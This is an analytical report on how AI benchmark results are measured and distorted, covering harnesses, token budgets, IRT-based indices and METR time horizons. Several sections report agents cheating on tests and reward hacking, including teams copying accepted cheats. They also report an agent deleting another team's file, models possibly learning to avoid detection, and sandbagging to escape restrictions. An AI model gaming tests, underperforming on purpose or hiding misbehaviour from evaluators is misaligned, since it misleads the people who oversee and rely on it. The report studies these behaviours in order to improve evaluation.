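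Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Without the other two figures, the standard estimate would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look no better than a model several months older. The spread between the estimates is also a warning. Counting cheating as success instead of failure changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by a factor of more than 20, compared with a one-point change in o4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified. It would be cleaner to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks, as Anthropic did after finding leaked answers on BrowseComp.

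METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones in software and research tasks. This judgment is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures, which an outside test is supposed to check. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions because of that review.

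### How often models cheat

The security company Gray Swan now publishes cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

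| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

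Gray Swan's rates are more useful for deciding which models' successful runs need the closest reading than for estimating how many benchmark points are false. Some of the behaviour Gray Swan counts would never raise a benchmark score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Many attempts to cheat on a benchmark also fail, as CAISI's records show. Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9% therefore doesn't mean that half of its benchmark points are false.

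Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When that record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although agents of this kind rarely did so when working alone. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Rates measured on single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of cheating in benchmark runs where many agents share their work.

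It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's models actually misbehave less than they did in June. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest misbehaviour rate METR had seen in a public model, and five months later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest on Gray Swan's list, but the two organizations used different tasks. METR warned in its June post that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. An outside tester can't tell from a low rate alone which of these has happened.

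### Does a broken test mean the progress is unreal?

OpenAI concluded from its first audit that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified were no longer evidence that a model was better at practical programming. This may well be right for the last few points. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% equals 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 nearly impossible ones, so the flawed tasks could account for the whole gain.

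The argument doesn't work for SWE-bench Pro, where the rise was much larger. The best score went from 23.3% (170 of 731 tasks) to 80.3% (587 tasks). The engineers' higher count of broken tasks was 249, which leaves 482 that the audit did not fault. The gain on those 482 would be smallest if all the early model's passes were among them and the later model also passed every broken task. Even then, the success rate on them would have roughly doubled, from 35% (170 tasks) to 70% (338 tasks).

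This calculation doesn't rule out copying, because a model that copies the original fix passes sound tasks too. But copying would have to account for at least 168 additional sound tasks to explain the whole increase. Artificial Analysis found that some models copied solutions, but the published accounts don't include the number of tasks affected. Reading the successful runs on the sound tasks would largely show how much copying contributed, though it would miss fixes that a model reproduced from memory with no sign of it in the run. Better set-ups may also have contributed to the increase.

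Most of the faults that OpenAI found reduce scores, which is another reason not to dismiss the progress. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, every model's score went up and the ranking stayed much the same. A fault that lowers two models' scores by the same number of points doesn't change the difference between them. It creates a false gain only if the newer model gets around it more often, for example because it has seen more of the fixes.

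The coding gains carry over unevenly to other tests. On FrontierCode, a separate programming test, scores rose from 13.4% for Opus 4.8 to 29.3% for Fable 5, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same two models are less than 2 points apart, at 82.7% and 84.3%, in a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the laboratories' documents. CAISI measured a clear gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified but almost none on its private PortBench. Evaluators have to check whether a gain is real for each pair of models, even when they already know that a benchmark is broken.

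Laboratories could rescore the old and new models on only the sound tasks, leaving out any that a model may have memorized. Anthropic did part of this for Claude Opus 4.7. It screened its SWE-bench results for signs of memorization and said the model's lead over Opus 4.6 remained without the flagged problems. But it didn't say which problems it had flagged or what the scores were without them, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

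## How much the test set-up changes a model's score

A model's score depends partly on how the tester sets up the test, even when the task is sound and the model passes it honestly. The tester chooses the harness, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, and whether to train the model further on similar work. Even minor settings can change the score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% on the science test GPQA, depending on configuration. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded if the memory limit is strict.

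The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model did on a test and how well it could have done. Researchers estimate it by changing one part of the set-up while keeping the model fixed.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gathered published results for techniques of this kind. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain,

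C′ / C

where C is the computing that went into training the model, and C′ is the computing it would take to train a plain model to the same score as the improved one. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so its gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques came out above 5, and the further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had low confidence in the individual figures. They also warned that such gains are often limited to one kind of task, whereas more training computing tends to help on many.

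### Changing the harness

A harness built for one kind of task can greatly change a model's score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then put it in a refinement loop, in which software repeatedly has the model improve its solution in response to feedback. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the same model scored 54% in this loop at $31 per puzzle, 38 times the original cost. Such a loop needs a way to check each attempt, and ARC puzzles provide one because a proposed rule has to reproduce the worked examples.

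Scores also differ between general-purpose harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial on 15 customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o solved ten with one harness and six with another. A difference of four tasks could be due to chance, but all three models in the trial did worst with the same harness.

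METR found much smaller differences when it replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect. It ran five models on the same tasks in both. These are their time horizons in minutes, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

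In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, so Sonnet 4.5's apparent 34% improvement may be noise. The differences for GPT-4o and o3 almost disappeared on METR's newer and larger set of tasks.

Two larger studies compare how much the harness and the model affect scores. The first, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in its developer's harness and in a common one, Terminus-2. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, scores ranged over 45 points between models and 9 points between harnesses. Terminus-2 makes a model plan, execute and finish in a fixed order, while Claude Code and Codex let it go back and correct its work.

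In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) used item response theory to estimate how much the model and the harness each contribute to the variation in coding agents' ability. On SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the harness for 14%, and the combination of the two for 5%. These estimates come from only 35 runs, and the interval for the harness share is 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

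The harness still matters when a new model comes out. Shi and colleagues' models range from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and Bulut's full set of SWE-bench runs covers almost three years. Any harness effect looks small beside differences that large. But two successive releases from one laboratory may be only 5 or 10 points apart, and a 9-point harness effect is then as large as the gain between them.

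Giving every model the same harness doesn't fully solve the problem, because a harness can suit one model and not another. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored 26% with the same agent, one of its worst results, and 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

### Larger budgets and more attempts

A test has to stop a model at some point, usually after a fixed number of tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular raised that limit on hacking tasks and reported the results in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points to the success rate, so later points took more tokens to gain than earlier ones. A test that stops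 at 2 million tokens can therefore considerably underestimate what a model can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget changes a model's time horizon, here the length of hacking task that the model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The effect is so large because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon.

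Other subjects respond differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models in one simple harness and compared the usual published budget with a larger one. The gains are averages over the six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
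| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on just 12 problems. The two software tests gained little because their usual token budgets are already large. When AISI started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens, increasing it to 10 million raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet extra tokens still didn't help. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

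These gains also depend on a generous scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct. A programmer with good tests can give a model that kind of feedback, but someone asking a question with no known answer can't, and also can't tell which of many answers to use. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

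### How set-ups distort comparisons between releases

A new model can seem to improve more than it did if testers got too little out of the old one. If a tester had measured one of AISI's best models at 2.5 million tokens and a new model of identical ability at 50 million, the published time horizon would have risen from 2 hours to 14 without any progress. Less extreme cases arise whenever testers improve their methods. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so comparing a score from before that date with a later one mixes the change in models with the change in harness.

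Running the old model again in the new set-up makes its score comparable with the new model's, but this isn't always possible. When METR changed its tasks and software, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness.

Testers can also try to get the best out of each model separately. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits the model, and then runs the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens. This reduces the risk of underrating a model, but the scores of two models may then come from different harnesses.

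Even when every model gets the same token budget, the size of that budget affects the measured rate of progress, because newer models make better use of a large one. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The steeper slope describes progress only for people willing to pay for long runs, so neither slope is correct for everyone.

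The opposite error is to make a released model look better than it is by testing it in conditions its users never get. OpenAI's preview of o3 set its record on ARC-AGI with far more computing power than the released version had. Switching off safeguards can have a similar effect. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, the agencies switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions of the American models, as The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That makes sense for measuring the greatest danger a model could pose, but a customer who wants help with the same task may get a refusal.

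A test with a high token budget can still be realistic. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60, much less than a day of a specialist's time.

### Dividing a gain between the model and the harness

When a laboratory changes the model and the harness together, four scores are needed to separate their effects. Here is an invented example:

| | Old harness | New harness |
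|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 49% | 63% |

A release that compares the old model in the old harness with the new model in the new harness shows a rise from 40% to 63%, or 23 points. If the harness is changed first, it adds 12 points (40 to 52) and the model adds 11 (52 to 63). If the model is changed first, it adds 9 points (40 to 49) and the harness adds 14 (49 to 63). The model therefore accounts for 9 to 11 points and the harness for 12 to 14.

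The two answers differ because the new model gains 2 points more from the new harness than the old model does:

(63 − 49) − (52 − 40) = 2

Those 2 points come from the model and the test set-up together, and no calculation can assign them to either one alone. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a difference that small could also be due to chance.

The gain from a new model can depend heavily on whether it is tested with tools. Anthropic published scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on BenchCAD, a design benchmark, both with and without tools. The score rose by 0.467 from Fable 5 without tools to Fable 5.1 with tools. Switching models added 0.061 without tools and 0.168 with them, so the new model accounts for between 13% and 36% of the total rise, depending on whether the model or the tools are changed first.

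Public results rarely include all four scores. Of the 111 models in Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 appear in only one harness. If a tester can do only one extra run, running the old model in the new harness is usually the most useful, because it shows how much of the gain people could have had without the new model.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers disagreed about whether a failure came from the models or from the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger step by step. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move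 without using tools.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles. The models did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. The researchers suggested that current methods might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

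Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the test:

- At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes stopped early, stating that the full list would be too long.
- In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a boat that holds three. With six or more pairs this is impossible, yet the test counted it as a failure.
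- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials.

Lawsen later described the reply as a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. In his corrected version, he concedes that most models failed well before they reached their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues added that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, which output limits can't explain. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also noted that models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

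*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to give only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of long answers, but it still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. But on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

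The models did make real mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi, but those mistakes may not reveal a barrier to reasoning. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticizes the Apple paper for passing over mundane explanations. A small, constant error rate could be one. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish five disks in 73% of its attempts, seven disks in 28%, eight in 8% and nine in less than 1%. Its score seems to collapse even though no single move has become harder. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

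If occasional slips are the problem, a harness that catches them should help, and one did. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The harness kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote goes the right way with probability

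pᵏ / ( pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ )

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99 and a move needs a lead of four votes, the system picks a wrong move about once in 96 million moves, provided the errors are independent. Using relatively small models without special training in reasoning, it solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. This shows that failing at eight disks in one long answer was a poor guide to what a system built on such models could do. It doesn't show that the models could have planned the solution themselves, because the harness divided the task into single moves.

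Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools, arguing that a correct answer from a program wouldn't show whether a model can reason through the steps. That is a reasonable choice for studying unaided reasoning, but it would be a mistake to use the result to forecast what people can get done with the model.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer may have trained or instructed it to hide a skill, or it may have worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions. A larger budget or better tools may not help, since a model that holds back in one set-up may hold back in all of them. Further training on the tasks is a stronger check, because a hidden skill should reappear after much less training than a new one requires. If an old model was holding back and its successor isn't, the comparison exaggerates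 progress, just as it does if testers ran the old model badly.

### Whether a gain from the harness is real

A gain from the harness is real for any user who can get the harness and afford to run it. In the invented example, a company that switches both the model and the harness solves 23 more tasks in every hundred, whichever change was responsible. The source of the gain may still matter before the purchase, because the company could get 12 of those 23 by keeping the old model and changing only the harness.

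The part of a score that comes from the harness is not evidence for a claim about the new model. If the harness is specialized, that part is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that each of the refinement harnesses it covers worked in a single domain.

The model may become harder to separate from its harness. ARC Prize expects companies to build general versions of these loops into their own services, where customers can no longer see them or switch them off. Outsiders will then be able to measure only the whole product.

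The most relevant score for judging danger is the best one anybody could get from a model, including with harnesses that don't exist yet. Because later techniques may raise a model's ability without retraining, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level in tests.

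## Trend lines and whether a release departs from them

A new frontier model usually beats the one before it, so a higher score alone doesn't show an unusual advance. To check for one, researchers compare the release with the pace of earlier releases. They need a scale that covers several years of models. A single benchmark rarely does, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to the maximum. Two widely used scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

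### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty. In many traditional versions, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains, the chance of success is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

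A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the set of values that best reproduces all the observed results.

The ECI applies this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and uses a model's score in place of the chance of success. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability.

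An invented example shows how this connects models that never took the same test. Three models take two tests with equal slopes:

| Model | Test A | Test B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on test A, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, which we can set at 0. The middle model scores 88% on test A, which puts its ability at 2. It scores only 27% on test B, so test B's difficulty is one unit above the model's ability, at 3. The new model scores 73% on test B, which puts its ability one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The old and new models are therefore four units apart, and the formula predicts that the new one would score 98% on test A.

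The real index links Epoch AI's 41 benchmarks in this way, through models tested on several of them. Its units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. A highly specialized model can score low despite being very good in its own field.

The units are arbitrary, so converting a score into time often helps. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. CAISI calculated a similar lag of eight months, but the two results are not fully independent because CAISI also used IRT and some of the same public benchmarks.

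The index becomes less precise as models approach the top of the available benchmarks. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of ability, while going from 95% to 96% takes almost six times as much, so a one-point error in the score changes the ability estimate far more near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simplified model of the ECI, in which one benchmark result gives an estimate of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, but a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4.

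Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The first model to do well on one may therefore get too much credit until more results come in.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which uses much the same mathematics but expresses a model's ability in human working time. It does not measure how long the model works.

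*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for METR's set of 228 software tasks. METR had software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times. It combined the times from successful attempts using the geometric mean, so that 30 minutes and two hours give one hour. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, and a program marked each run as a success or a failure.

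METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose the fit gives α = 4.8 and β = 0.6. The horizon is then 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same curve predicts 77% success on tasks of about an hour and 23% on tasks of about 17 hours. Predicted success reaches 80% only on tasks of 52 minutes or less, so people could rely on this "four-hour model" only for much shorter jobs.

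The logarithm means that each doubling of task length counts as an equal step in difficulty. If horizons double at a constant rate, they form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a change of pace bends the line. METR's chart covers models since 2019, and many people use it to forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

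### The change of pace around 2024

Progress on both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up around 2024, but Epoch AI has published two descriptions of the ECI's rise that seem to disagree. In the first, the growth rate of the best scores changed once, in April 2024, when it rose by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI also found a 40% speedup in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

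In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The best scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. The two analyses don't fully agree. The other analysis put the old pace at 8 points a year, not 6, and its bend in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning models.

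The shape of the lines explains most of the difference in dates. On the day reasoning models appeared, their line starts at 137.3, while the other line is at only about 132.6. The second account therefore includes a sudden jump of nearly 5 points, about nine months of progress at the old pace. A single line with a bend can't jump, so it has to steepen earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch's two lines meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards, so a bend that spring is roughly what one would expect from the same data.

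The two analyses also start at different times. The later one leaves out everything before 2023 and starts its slower trend line with GPT-4. In the earlier data, GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5, which was released a year before. Including that gain probably raised the estimate of the old pace. The two descriptions are compatible, and both put the recent pace at about twice the old one.

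A chart can appear to bend by chance, so Epoch AI also tested whether assuming acceleration predicts later results better than assuming a steady pace. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. For each of four measures of ability, Epoch fitted each kind of curve to the early models, measured how well it predicted results over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

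Three of the measures showed acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch built from several mathematics tests. For these three, two separate lines predicted best, with a jump for reasoning models and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish which curve progress is following.

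The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch suggests that laboratories may not have trained models for such restricted conditions, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

The acceleration is thus well supported for the work these scales cover, mostly programming and mathematics. Laboratories have trained models heavily for both because a program can check the answers. Part of the jump may also come from using more computation per answer. That increase came at about the same time as reasoning models, and Epoch's data can't separate the two effects.

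### Claude Opus 4.6 against the trend

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured, at about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later. METR's estimates at the time implied that horizons had been doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023, so the trend predicted

5 hours × 2^(2.5 / 4.3) ≈ 7.5 hours

METR estimated about 12 hours. On the 4.3-month trend, that puts Opus 4.6 nearly three months ahead of schedule. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Here is what different values in that range would mean for the pace since Opus 4.5, if we treat the earlier model's five hours as exact:

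| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower end) | 30 months |
| 7.5 hours (trend) | 4.3 months |
| 12 hours (estimate) | 2 months |
| 66 hours (upper end) | 3 weeks |

The trend's prediction lies well inside the interval, but so do almost no progress and extremely rapid progress, so this figure alone doesn't show whether progress stayed on trend. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would reveal more about the gap between them than comparing their separate horizons.

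Opus 4.6 was slightly behind the trend on the ECI. Epoch AI gives it 155.0, while Epoch's trend line for reasoning models stood at 157.1 on the release date. That score is within the 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model, which ran from 154.4 to 161.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scored 156.2. The central estimates alone don't justify calling Opus 4.6 a leap on one scale or a small disappointment on the other.

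A single release can reveal a departure from the trend only if its score falls outside Epoch's interval. In February 2026, a model had to score 4.2 points above the line to do that, which is more than three and a half months of progress. Labs now often release new models more frequently than that, so a modest change of pace becomes visible only when several releases in a row fall on the same side of the line.

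Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that her January forecasts were much too conservative. Her median guess had been a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and a result near 12 hours in February made that look low. This is a reasonable use of a noisy estimate, which can justify changing a forecast without proving that the trend has changed.

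### How reliable are the horizons?

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly every task up to that length, its horizon depends on a handful of longer ones. Cotra notes that METR more often had to guess how long those would take people. A few doubtful runs can change the result enormously, as the cheating runs did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

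Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The intervals around the horizons grew by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

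If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, correcting them would reduce horizons of 5 and 12 hours to 2.5 and 6 hours, but the second would still be 2.4 times the first. The doubling time can be distorted only if the percentage error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, and the public data can't rule this out.

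Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

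Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted the results of tasks left out of the fit better than a standard logistic version. The largest corrections are to older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of which moved outside METR's original intervals. The finding matters less for recent models, because the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to linear for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR has tried. A sudden rise in the horizon might then reflect tasks that take people longer but are no harder for AI.

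They also found that repeated runs add little information, as on Terminal-Bench-Science. When a model repeated a task, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If runs were independent, that share would be about 60%.

Even with these corrections, the horizon may not apply to other work. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which how long a task takes humans only weakly predicted AI success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

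Some of that gap comes from converting one scale into the other, and METR didn't measure those horizons. Internal work also differs from METR's tasks in how people choose, describe and judge it. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to ignore, and it suggests that a time horizon describes performance on self-contained software tasks and is a poor guide to the length of assignment people can give a model at work.

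### METR's update of November 2026

METR has since added tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow roughly tenfold in a year, compared with sevenfold when the doubling time is 4.3 months.

The drop in doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months is weak evidence of a further speed-up, because the tasks changed as well as the models, and the 4.3-month figure includes the slower progress of 2023. The drop also makes little difference when judging a single release. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the prediction for Opus 4.6 would have been 8.1 hours instead of 7.5, which is still well inside the interval.

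The results on tasks that require judgement were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

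These results support Epoch's caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks with checkable answers. They don't show that judgement has stopped improving, because a single round of evaluation can't show a trend. Progress on tasks that require judgement is hard to track because experts must assess each result, and counting the test designs that METR's staff would use could miss rapid improvement before the first success.

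### Errors that a combined index keeps

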